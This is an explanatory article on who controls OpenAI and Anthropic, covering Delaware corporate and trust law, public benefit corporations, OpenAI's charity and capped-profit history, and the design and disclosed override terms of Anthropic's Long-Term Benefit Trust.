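# Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic: the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the public's say

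## Boards, shares, charities and trusts: how a company is controlled

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are American companies that build large artificial intelligence models. Both say they work for the benefit of humanity, and both have investors who expect a return. Who controls them, meaning who can choose, overrule or stop the people in charge, and how much say does the public have?

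The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints the directors of the business, OpenAI Group, on terms that the company agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. Most of its directors are elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. A company belonging to Anthropic's seven founders holds 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else that shareholders decide.

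Both descriptions leave out exceptions, some of them large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and the employees together can overrule the Trust. That conclusion came from a close reading of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a page by critics of OpenAI, reports that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business. Judging how much these facts matter requires knowing a little law, mostly that of Delaware, where both companies incorporated.

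### What shareholders, directors and executives decide

Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board of directors manages a company's business or directs the people who manage it. The board normally picks the executives, most importantly the chief executive, and they hire the staff and make the daily decisions. Shareholders elect the directors, can remove them, and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger, a sale of nearly all the company's assets or a change to the charter (the founding document, which Delaware calls the certificate of incorporation). Unless the charter provides otherwise, shareholders cannot order the board to release a product or to hold one back. According to an Open Casebook text on corporate law, only the board can propose a change to the charter, and both the board and a majority of the shares must approve it.

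Elections therefore matter a great deal, because those who cannot instruct the directors can still replace them, and the directors know it. Under Delaware's default rules, holders of a majority of the votes can remove a director at any time and without giving a reason. If a company staggers its directors' terms over two or three years, shareholders can remove them only for cause, unless the charter says otherwise. A board cannot avoid elections by never calling them, because the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter requires one every year. If the company misses the date by 30 days, any shareholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to order a meeting.

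When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it observed that only stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors. Every important mechanism of accountability in corporate law, it said, therefore pushes directors toward the stockholders' financial interests, and in response it made the Trust a stockholder.

However, this power only lets its holder change who makes decisions, usually after a decision has been made, and it works only if the holder finds out in time what the board is doing.

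A shareholder can also control a company without a majority of the votes. Delaware's rules on self-dealing treat a shareholder as controlling if it has a majority of the votes in electing directors, can pick most of the board, or has at least a third of the votes and enough managerial authority to give it equivalent power. In one Delaware case, the board wanted to move the company to Nevada, which required a majority of the outstanding shares, and the chief executive held about 49% of the votes. Vice Chancellor Fioravanti thought the vote was almost certain to succeed under the statute. Based on the wording of the self-dealing rules, Anthropic appears to have two controlling shareholders, because the Trust picks most of the board and the founders' company has most of the general vote.

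### How share classes separate votes from money

Each share carries one vote unless the company's charter sets a different rule, as charters often do. A charter can create several classes of shares, give each class a different number of votes per share or none, and let one class elect certain directors.

Suppose a company issues 900 Class A shares to investors, with one vote each, and 100 Class B shares to its founder, with ten votes each. All 1,000 shares earn the same dividend, so the investors collect 90% of the profits. But the founder has 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or about 53%, which is enough to choose the whole board.

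Now the company issues a single Class C share to a guardian. The share pays nothing and has no general vote, but the charter lets its holder elect three of the five directors. The founder's 53% is now enough to elect only the other two, so the guardian, who gains nothing when profits rise, decides who runs the company.

The founder could not easily get rid of the guardian. When a class elects its own directors, only that class can remove them without cause. To abolish the Class C share, the founder would have to change the charter, and the board, which includes three members elected by the guardian, would have to propose the change. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter also gives a class a separate vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights, so the guardian could vote no. But whoever writes the charter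 can also include a way around the guardian, so the guardian's protection depends on the charter's exact terms.

The separate vote offers limited protection. At Fox Corporation, Class B shares vote and Class A shares mostly do not. In 2022 Fox's board proposed to shield the company's officers from paying damages for careless decisions. Class A holders argued that they should have had a vote of their own because they were losing a right to sue. The Delaware courts ruled in 2024 that the statute gave them no separate vote, because the right to sue was not a special right of their class.

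Shares with unequal votes are now common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of share, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Ritter also found that technology companies with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4. This is weak evidence that founders' control makes companies better, because founders of the most sought-after companies are best placed to insist on keeping their votes. Anthropic differs from other companies with several share classes in that a body with no financial stake fills most of its board seats.

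### Charities and the attorney general

A US charity has no shares and no owners. It can own property, including a company, and can take in more than it spends. But nobody may take the surplus as profit, and the directors must use the charity's assets for its stated purpose. Because there are no shareholders to elect directors, the sitting directors of many charities choose their own successors. In Delaware, the governing body of a corporation without stock can change the charter by majority vote, unless the charter gives members a vote on the change.

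That would leave the directors answering to nobody, so the law gives the job of overseeing them to the attorney general, the state's chief law officer. The idea comes from English law. ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law* traces it to *Morice v Bishop of Durham*, an early nineteenth-century case in which the judge held that a trust needs somebody in whose favour a court can enforce it. Charities are exempt from this rule because the attorney general enforces their trusts. American states also rely on the attorney general, who can investigate a charity, take its directors to court and object when it disposes of its assets. Members of the public can complain to the attorney general but usually cannot sue.

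Responsibility for protecting the public's interest in a charity therefore rests with one official, the state attorney general, who may act, negotiate or do nothing. Voters elect the attorney general in both California and Delaware. When a charity controls a business, the attorney general's authority extends partly to the business, because the charity's directors must use their votes there for the charity's purpose. This authority gave the two states leverage over OpenAI.

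### Trusts that serve a purpose

In an ordinary trust, a trustee holds property for the benefit of other people, who can go to court if the trustee neglects them. In a purpose trust, the trustees hold property to advance an aim rather than to benefit particular people. English law generally refuses to recognise purpose trusts unless they are charitable, because no one can enforce them. Delaware allows them, but under the Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023), the purpose can be changed only by set legal routes.

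Some business owners put their company's shares into a purpose trust so that the people who make decisions do not gain directly when profits rise (Oregon State Bar, 2025).

The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which became law in August 2025 and also applies to older trusts, now governs who can make trustees do their job. The trust document can name an "enforcer" and give that enforcer the sole right to sue. If it doesn't name one, the Court of Chancery can appoint one. Someone with an interest in the trust's purpose may ordinarily ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, but the act excludes anyone whose interest is merely "a general public interest".

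Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust of this sort, and its aim mirrors the company's own, which includes the long-term benefit of humanity. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who designed the Trust, lists who may enforce it: the company itself, and groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company for long enough. If the trustees neglected the public, only the company they oversee and those stockholders could take them to court. Members of the public could not, and the Trust, unlike a charity, has no attorney general to enforce its purpose.

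### The public benefit corporation

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, or PBCs. A PBC is a for-profit company that has shareholders, dividends and a board like any other, but its charter also states a public purpose. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated purpose, but it does not specify how much weight each should get.

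The statute makes this duty easy to meet. A director satisfies it with a decision that is informed, free of personal interest and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares does not by itself count as a personal interest. Unless the charter says otherwise, a director with no conflict of interest who gets the balance wrong has not acted in bad faith or disloyally. Such a director often won't have to pay damages, because charters commonly exempt directors from paying for anything less than bad faith or disloyalty.

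Being a public benefit corporation gives a company's directors more discretion. If they delay a profitable model because it might be dangerous, they can tell angry shareholders that the law lets them weigh the public's interest alongside profit. They can give much the same answer to everyone else if they release the model anyway. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that this legal form permits directors to consider the public's interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public or give them a reason to consider it. Anthropic added the Trust to address this.

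Under the statute, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Ordinary shareholder suits on a company's behalf have no such minimum, according to the Open Casebook text. Directors owe no duty to any person because of that person's interest in the public benefit. These provisions give the general public no right to sue and the attorney general no role.

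For a company the size of Anthropic, the two thresholds are far apart. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, gives a closing price of $88.91 on 20 November 2026, at which $2 million buys about 22,500 shares. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the company has around 17 billion shares, so 2% would cost roughly $30 billion. Because Anthropic is listed, any group of people who can pool $2 million can bring a case, though they would still have to show that the directors failed the lenient test above. OpenAI Group has not listed its shares, so a plaintiff there needs 2%.

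Every two years a PBC must also report to its shareholders on how well it has promoted its purpose. It doesn't have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

A PBC can drop its status through an ordinary change to its charter. The board proposes the change, and a majority of the voting stock must approve it, along with any class of stock whose special rights it would harm. Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote for some such changes, and teaching material from AALS (2021), the association of American law schools, still lists that rule, but the present statute has no special threshold. A company can set a higher one in its charter. Under the default rules alone, Anthropic would need the agreement of its board, most of which the Trust elects, and of the founders' company, with its 50.1%. A nonprofit corporation without stock may not merge with a PBC, so OpenAI could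 not merge the Foundation into the business.

### Four kinds of power

Besides holding shares or board seats, people and institutions can influence a company by choosing its directors, vetoing a decision, withholding something it needs, or giving it legally binding orders.

The power to choose directors affects everything the company does, but slowly and indirectly. It is much weaker when the people who choose the directors are also the directors.

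A veto is narrower and quicker. Its holder can stop a plan but cannot put another in its place. Examples include a share class's right to a separate vote and the power of the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee to halt a model's release. Contracts can also create vetoes, since the Delaware Code lets a company make agreements with its shareholders despite the rule that the board manages the business.

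Investors, suppliers and employees can put pressure on both companies without holding any legal office, by withholding the money, computing power or work the companies depend on. According to Zinner, the chipmaker Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers financing to help pay for it. Google has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $10 billion more if certain conditions are met. Contracts limit how freely suppliers can withdraw, and those that do lose a customer. Employees face fewer obstacles because they can resign and work elsewhere.

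Legislatures, courts and government agencies can command a company by law. A valid order binds the company no matter who holds its shares or what its charter says, and this is the only one of these powers that citizens can influence by voting.

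## 2015 to 2022: OpenAI's charity takes on investors and Anthropic is founded

OpenAI's founders expected someone to build very powerful AI and did not want Google to be the one. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails from a later lawsuit and OpenAI's blog posts.

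That November Altman proposed a Delaware nonprofit, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published. He, Musk and the machine learning researcher Ilya Sutskever would form the board and elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied that the structure didn't seem optimal and that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better.

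OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit in December, saying that freedom from financial obligations would let it focus on benefiting people rather than shareholders. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Musk, Altman, Amazon's cloud business and other backers committed $1 billion, but by OpenAI's own account, which Fortune (2024) reported, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else.

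### What the charity's founding documents required

OpenAI attached its founding documents to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it filed with California's attorney general. The certificate of incorporation from December 2015 irrevocably dedicated the charity's property to its purposes and barred any private person from profiting from its income or assets. If the charity dissolved, any assets left after paying its debts would go to another charity or to a government. The commitment to openness was much looser, since the charity would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" and the directors would judge when that was.

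Under the bylaws, the sitting directors were the charity's only members, and only members could elect directors, remove them or amend the bylaws. They needed no reason to remove a director. None of the section headings in the bylaws refers to the rule on dangerous technology that Altman had proposed.

The form, which the attorney general received in August 2017, lists three directors: Musk, Altman and Christopher Clark. It does not list Sutskever, by then the research director, or Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, although both would soon play a large part in deciding who would control OpenAI.

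### The founders' argument over control in 2017

The argument started with the price of computers. OpenAI was training a system to play the video game Dota 2 and found that it needed far more computing power than expected. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to increase its graphics processors from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible, with equipment costing up to $12 million. He believed less than $10 billion worth of hardware could ultimately be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can.

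Brockman's notes from that month record Musk saying that a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any more, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Brockman sketched a path in which OpenAI would become a for-profit company in 2018 and later a government project, with question marks for the date. So the founders mostly agreed about bringing in investors, but they fell out over who would be in charge.

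Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the shares, according to a message from Shivon Zilis, a go-between for him and OpenAI. In mid-September he proposed a board on which first-round investors would appoint four directors and ordinary shareholders would elect three, at first Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. Most of the first-round money would be Musk's. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". If the board grew to 16, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes.

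But each new director would have needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so Musk's four appointees on a board of seven could have blocked every new appointment and kept their majority indefinitely.

On 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever warned Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended now. Musk had argued that their freedom to quit was their greatest power. They disagreed, because a company close to AGI would matter much more than any individual who might leave. They had doubts about Altman too, and asked why he cared so much about being chief executive and how AGI connected to his political goals. They admitted that they had neglected the question of control because they expected to do well from their own shares.

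Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who paid for their start-up. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

OpenAI chose which of these emails to publish while Musk was suing it, in a case that later went to a jury, so its commentary on them gives one side of the dispute. Still, Musk's description of the board is in his own words, and Brockman and Sutskever are unlikely to have invented the passage about their own greed. Their main argument is also sound. They argued that a structure should be judged by what it would let someone do if they later changed their mind, which applies to Altman, or anyone else who runs such a company, as much as it did to Musk.

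Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI said at the time that Tesla's growing interest in AI gave him a conflict of interest (Fortune, 2019). OpenAI later said he had also proposed moving the whole project into Tesla. On 31 January he had written that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that OpenAI's biggest tool was the moral high ground, and that to keep it, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit.

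### The Charter of 2018

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles separate from its certificate of incorporation, which lawyers also call a charter. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the central passage in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). In that passage, OpenAI states that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values if this would avoid a race that crowded out safety.

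The charity later wrote the mission into its legal purpose. Its 2015 certificate referred to funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes later articles under which the charity exists to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

### How the capped-profit company worked

By 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars, but donors had given it about $135 million. It could not sell shares in a charity, so it set up a company beneath the charity, OpenAI LP, and let investors put money there. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company and said that no existing legal structure it knew of struck the right balance.

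OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, a form of business in which a general partner runs things while limited partners supply money or work and share in the profits. The chain of control ran as follows:

1. The charity's board, which chose its own members, stood at the top.
2. The charity controlled the general partner, and so had the right to manage the business. OpenAI's paperwork for investors used the words "general partner" to mean the charity itself.
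3. OpenAI LP, the operating company, employed most of the staff, then about 100 people, and did the research.
4. Investors and employees were limited partners. They had a claim on profits but no vote on who sat on the charity's board.

Every limited partner signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if this cost them some or all of their stake. An investor who lost money because the board held back a dangerous model would therefore have had a weak legal case.

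The charity negotiated a limit on returns with each investor. For the first round, the limit was 100 times the investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples later. TechCrunch calculated that for someone who invested $10 million, the limit would take effect only after the stake had returned $1 billion. If the stake earned $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the charity would receive the remaining $500 million.

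So the cap would have no effect unless OpenAI became one of the most profitable investments in history. OpenAI answered that AGI would be worth orders of magnitude more than the company owed investors and staff, so nearly all of the value would go to the charity. That argument is reasonable if one accepts the premise. If OpenAI made less than that, the arrangement would pay investors much as an ordinary start-up would, and TechCrunch reported worries that OpenAI would end up no different from one.

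The cap was also easy to change. According to The Economist's *Non-profit motives*, OpenAI changed the rules so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. Four increases would take the limit on that $10 million stake from $1 billion to about $2.1 billion. OpenAI then abolished the caps in October 2025, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Investors gained from this, so they could not have called it a broken promise to them. OpenAI had also warned in its 2019 announcement that it might update the structure "as the world changes".

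As a final safeguard, only a minority of the charity's directors could hold stakes in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision to pay investors or employees.

In March 2019 the board had eight members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company, while Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Tasha McCauley and Zilis did not. The five outsiders could outvote the three executives, which gave them real authority over Altman. But the conflict-of-interest rule covered only financial stakes, not friendship, deference or a director's wish to keep a job at the company. Hoffman's charitable foundation was an investor, and OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement whether that counted as a stake or who would decide whether a conflict existed.

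### Microsoft's investment and the AGI clause

OpenAI's rivals belonged to companies with huge cloud businesses and did not have to pay market rates for computing. In July 2019 Microsoft, which also had a cloud business, invested $1 billion in OpenAI. To cover its costs, OpenAI planned to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it. OpenAI said that building a product was the obvious way to cover those costs, but would mean changing its focus.

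The licence covered only "pre-AGI" technology, so Microsoft would have no commercial rights to a system that reached AGI. The charity's board, which had six members when VentureBeat reported on the arrangement, would decide when OpenAI had reached that point. On paper, a few unpaid or lightly paid directors could deny these rights to one of the world's largest companies by passing a resolution. Together with the cap, the clause was supposed to keep AGI out of investors' hands.

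They might never have made such a declaration. The Charter's definition did not specify how to measure "most economically valuable work", or whether a system that could do the work but was not yet in use would count. A declaration would also have antagonised the company that supplied much of OpenAI's money and computing power, and very probably led to a court case.

A later contract further reduced the directors' freedom. Willison cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, on an undisclosed 2023 agreement. It defined OpenAI as having reached AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The test therefore depended on potential profit, and Microsoft would have kept its rights to a scientifically powerful system that could earn only modest revenue. Willison concluded that another renegotiation ended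 the clause in April 2026.

### Why former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic

Seven people left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in early 2021. They included Dario Amodei, who had been vice president of research, and his sister Daniela. The group had helped build GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, and had studied "scaling laws", the regular way models improve as developers train them with more data and computing power.

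Anthropic's founders have given a gentle explanation for starting the company and a harsher one. The gentle one comes from *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview in which both spoke of a "focused research bet" on training large models and doing safety research on them. Dario Amodei said they had been making this bet inside a larger organisation and came to want one that would make all its strategic decisions with the bet in mind.

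He was blunter about four years after leaving, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said OpenAI's leaders broadly accepted that larger models would keep getting better, but his group felt those leaders were not taking seriously the need to build the technology in the right way. He declined to go into the reasons, and the criticism would carry more weight with an example. He also had an interest in making it, since by then he ran a direct competitor. In both answers he faulted the people in charge, whom the charity's board had the power to replace, rather than OpenAI's legal structure.

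The founders incorporated Anthropic in Delaware as a public benefit corporation. Its 2021 certificate, which Willison (2026) quotes from state records, commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions changed this to "the long term benefit of humanity", and Anthropic kept nearly the same wording in its 2026 prospectus. The change probably matters little in law, since either phrase leaves the directors to decide what benefits humanity, but the newer one makes it easier to defend a decision that gives up some benefit to people now for safety later.

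Daniela Amodei explained Anthropic's choice of legal form in a Stanford talk, *Corporate Structure for Ethical AI* (Stanford eCorner, 2024). The founders had considered a nonprofit, a limited liability company and an ordinary corporation. They wanted to issue shares to investors, which a charity cannot do. They also wanted some protection if shareholders sued over a decision that put the mission ahead of profit, though she called that protection "not perfect". Her example was a future model, "Claude 7", that Anthropic might hold back because it was unsure the model was safe. She said displeased shareholders would pose a much bigger risk in an ordinary corporation.

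Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. He thought the delay had real commercial consequences. This is his own account, but it fits what his sister said the legal form was for. It also shows the limits of that form, because the company's leaders chose to wait and nothing in the certificate would have forced them to.

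Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had no charity controlling it and did not cap investors' returns. Anthropic later said it had been developing a different check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, since it was founded.

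## 2023: Anthropic creates the Long-Term Benefit Trust

In 2021, Anthropic's founders wrote an early version of the Trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for the Series A funding round. The committee would not elect a director until 2023, so the company and its lawyers used the two years to look for weaknesses in the design and to search for members. In May 2023, when the Series C round closed, Anthropic changed its charter and gave the committee's role to a trust. It announced the details that September.

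### How the Trust's power was meant to grow

The new charter created Class T shares, which only the Trust holds. These shares let the trustees elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and finally three, and remove the directors they had elected. Investors in the Series C and later rounds got one board seat. Holders of the ordinary voting shares, including the founders, would elect the remaining director.

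The timing of the later seats depended partly on how much money Anthropic raised. Under the certificate of incorporation, the Trust would gain the third seat, and with it the power to choose most of the board, on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. TIME reported that Anthropic then raised about $7 billion in a year, mostly from Amazon and Google, and the dates moved up to July 2024 for the second seat and November 2024 for the third.

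Anthropic said it was going slowly because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested arrangement, and because it guessed that a young company works best when few people have a say in running it. It expected outside checks to matter more as the company's effects on society grew.

The Class T shares also entitled the Trust to advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company or its business. From July 2024, for example, Anthropic had to give the trustees five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of shares carrying half or more of the votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a later reading of the certificate, describes a similar rule for transfers of sufficiently capable models.

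Five days' notice gave the trustees much less power than a veto would have. In that time they could argue with the board or replace the directors they had elected, but replacing them would stop a sale only if those directors were a majority of the board.

### The first trustees

Anthropic named five trustees in 2023:

- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation
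- Kanika Bahl, chief executive of the development charity Evidence Action
- Neil Buddy Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chaired the Trust
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety
- Zach Robinson, interim chief executive of the charity Effective Ventures US

Anthropic's leaders, whom the Trust was supposed to check, chose the first trustees. Anthropic says its board chose them after a year of searching and interviews, while TIME reported that the company's executives did. The two accounts may describe the same people, since Dario and Daniela Amodei were both executives and directors.

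Sitting trustees formally choose later trustees by vote, after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive and considering their views. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms. Morley and colleagues explained that the terms are short so that trustees' peers re-evaluate them often. A trustee who annoys the others may therefore be gone within a year, although the company cannot remove a trustee this way by itself.

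Trustees are "compensated only for their time and service", as Anthropic later put it, so their pay does not rise with the company's value.

### Why the designers chose this arrangement

Anthropic's argument started with people who have no contract with the company. Customers, workers and suppliers can refuse its terms or ask for better ones, but someone harmed by an attack that a criminal planned with an AI model cannot, because that person never dealt with the company. Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities. Anthropic expected AI to produce unusually large ones, good and bad, and thought that laws and social norms had not caught up.

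Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation let directors weigh the company's effects on outsiders, but the shareholders who chose the directors would lose money if the company gave up revenue to protect those outsiders. The Trust's designers therefore wanted what Anthropic called "a different kind of stockholder", with the usual power over directors but no financial reason to favour profit.

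The trustees were there to deal with extreme events and long-range questions. For example, they could make sure that Anthropic's leaders, when tempted to release first, had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks or to protect them against theft by a foreign state. Anthropic said it did not expect the trustees to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, where it thought profit and public benefit rarely conflicted.

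The trustees of a purpose trust can hold the shares that carry this power. They can also choose their own successors, much as the directors of a nonprofit hospital do, so the investors have no ordinary vote on who holds the power. A Delaware trust institution serves as an additional, administrative trustee, whose narrow job is to keep the Trust under Delaware's courts and law.

The Trust is less one-sided than its name suggests because it shares the company's purpose. The trustees must see that Anthropic strikes the balance the law requires of a PBC, so they would neglect part of their duty if they ignored profit. OpenAI's investors, by contrast, had signed an agreement that put the mission first. Morley and colleagues did not explain why they preferred this kind of trust to a charitable one, which the attorney general would have supervised.

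### Why shareholders kept an override

The designers provided three ways to make large changes to the Trust or its rights:

1. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
2. The trustees and Anthropic's directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the right to elect most of the board.
3. A large enough majority of the shareholders could make the change without the trustees.

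Morley and colleagues called the last route "a kind of failsafe" that protects shareholders from the trustees. The required majority would grow as Anthropic gained experience with the Trust and as the company's technology became more powerful. Anthropic added that people rarely get an arrangement like this right on the first try, and that it was not ready to offer the Trust as an example for others.

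There is a good case for some kind of override. Only the trustees vote on who serves as a trustee, so if they turned out to be incompetent, or an outside group won them over, the company would be stuck with them unless the Trust could be changed. Investors might also have refused to put in billions of dollars without a way out. But the Trust exists so that somebody can act against shareholders' financial interests, and shareholders are most likely to use an override when the trustees do that. Even if shareholders never used it, the override could make trustees more cautious about opposing them.

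Legal scholars have since treated the override as the main difference between the two companies. In a paper that Fortune (2026) described, Fried and Reiter thought Anthropic's model was better than OpenAI's, but they did not credit it with resolving the conflict between investors and mission. They pointed out that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can end the Trust. How much this matters depends on the size of the supermajority and who could assemble it, and Anthropic disclosed neither in 2023.

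### What the missing documents left open

In May 2024 AI Lab Watch, a website that tracked the safety practices of AI companies, published a widely discussed post titled *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The post pointed out that Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor the size of the shareholder majority that could override the trustees. Amazon and Google might hold so many shares that a few profit-minded investors could easily form that majority. The post asked Anthropic to publish the rules for changing the Trust, promise to announce any changes and say whether the trustees had elected anyone. It did not argue that the Trust should have as much power as possible.

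AI Lab Watch also argued that Anthropic could easily publish a few percentages, so it had probably withheld them because they looked bad. The secrecy is only weak evidence of that, because companies routinely keep agreements with their investors private, including ones that would not embarrass them.

Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, answered part of this in an interview with TIME the same month. He said Amazon and Google owned no voting shares, so they could not elect directors and their shares would not count toward a supermajority. The Series B shares, many of which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought before it collapsed, also carried no votes. This was a good answer to the worry about Amazon and Google, but he did not identify the shareholders who could vote.

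In June 2024 AI Lab Watch obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from the State of Delaware, where anyone can order a copy. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quoted the thresholds shareholders had to meet to change the certificate's rules on the Trust. They could do so by either of two routes, both of which became harder in November 2025. Neither route counted non-voting shares or the Trust's own shares. The preferred shares in the table below are the kind investors usually buy.

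| Route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes, all of which must succeed | A majority of the founders' voting shares, a majority of Series A shares and a majority of the other voting preferred shares | 75% of the founders' voting shares, 50% of Series A shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares |
| One combined vote | 75% of all votes | 85% of all votes |

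These terms gave the founders a large part in any override. Investors needed the founders' support to win the separate votes. They could win the combined vote without the founders only if the founders held no more than 25% of it at first, or 15% from November 2025. Public records did not reveal the founders' share, partly because only some Series C shares carried votes. If it was above those levels, the investors alone could not have overridden the trustees, and the main danger to the Trust would have been an alliance between investors and founders.

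AI Lab Watch called Anthropic's earlier description "odd and misleading" because the company had referred to sufficiently large supermajorities, while one route had required only simple majorities of three groups. The criticism seems fair, though getting three groups to agree separately can be harder than it sounds, particularly when one group is the people who set up the Trust. AI Lab Watch acknowledged that Anthropic might have been describing the trust agreement instead.

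The certificate contained another protection that Anthropic had not advertised, a requirement that at least 75% of the board also approve any change to the Trust's rights. On a full board of five, that meant four directors. Once the Trust had elected three of the five, any change weakening the Trust would have needed votes from at least two of them, and the trustees could have removed those directors before they voted.

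AI Lab Watch found no major flaw in the certificate and counted this as a small point in Anthropic's favour, but asked for a corporate law expert to read it too. Most of its questions now concerned the unpublished trust agreement. If that agreement had weaker terms, shareholders might be able to override the Trust without amending the certificate.

The agreement gives the company and long-standing shareholders the right to enforce the Trust. On the ordinary reading, this means they can sue trustees who break the Trust's rules but cannot overrule trustees who follow them. AI Lab Watch feared that the right was a straightforward way to subvert the Trust, which was probably a misunderstanding. A more likely problem is that neither the company nor its investors have an obvious reason to sue trustees for being too lenient.

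Other unpublished agreements also mattered. According to loops, the certificate for a time required either the investors' director or 61% of the board to approve certain matters, which a confidential agreement listed. The Trust's three directors would make up only 60% of a five-member board, so they could not have dismissed the chief executive by themselves if that decision was on the list. Anthropic later dropped this rule from the certificate, though loops thought the confidential agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers.

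loops also found references to a voting agreement that the Trust had apparently signed, and which might have limited its choice of directors. By then Anthropic had amended its certificate again, and loops found nothing in it that let other shareholders override the trustees. Even converting the Class T shares into ordinary ones required the Trust's consent. The override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, as AI Lab Watch had suspected it might be two years earlier.

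That agreement remained private for more than three years after the Trust began, although people had been asking for it since 2024. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still called the Trust opaque. Four days later, Anthropic filed the agreement with its application to sell shares to the public. It was one of 33 exhibits catalogued in Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

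### Late appointments and empty seats

Some of the criticism relied only on public information. Vox had reported in 2023 that the Trust would elect a fifth director that autumn. Nothing more appeared in public until the end of May 2024, when Anthropic announced that the trustees had elected Jay Kreps, chief executive of the data company Confluent. AI Lab Watch welcomed the appointment but still wanted to know whether it had happened on schedule. Another director left around the same time, so the board stayed at four.

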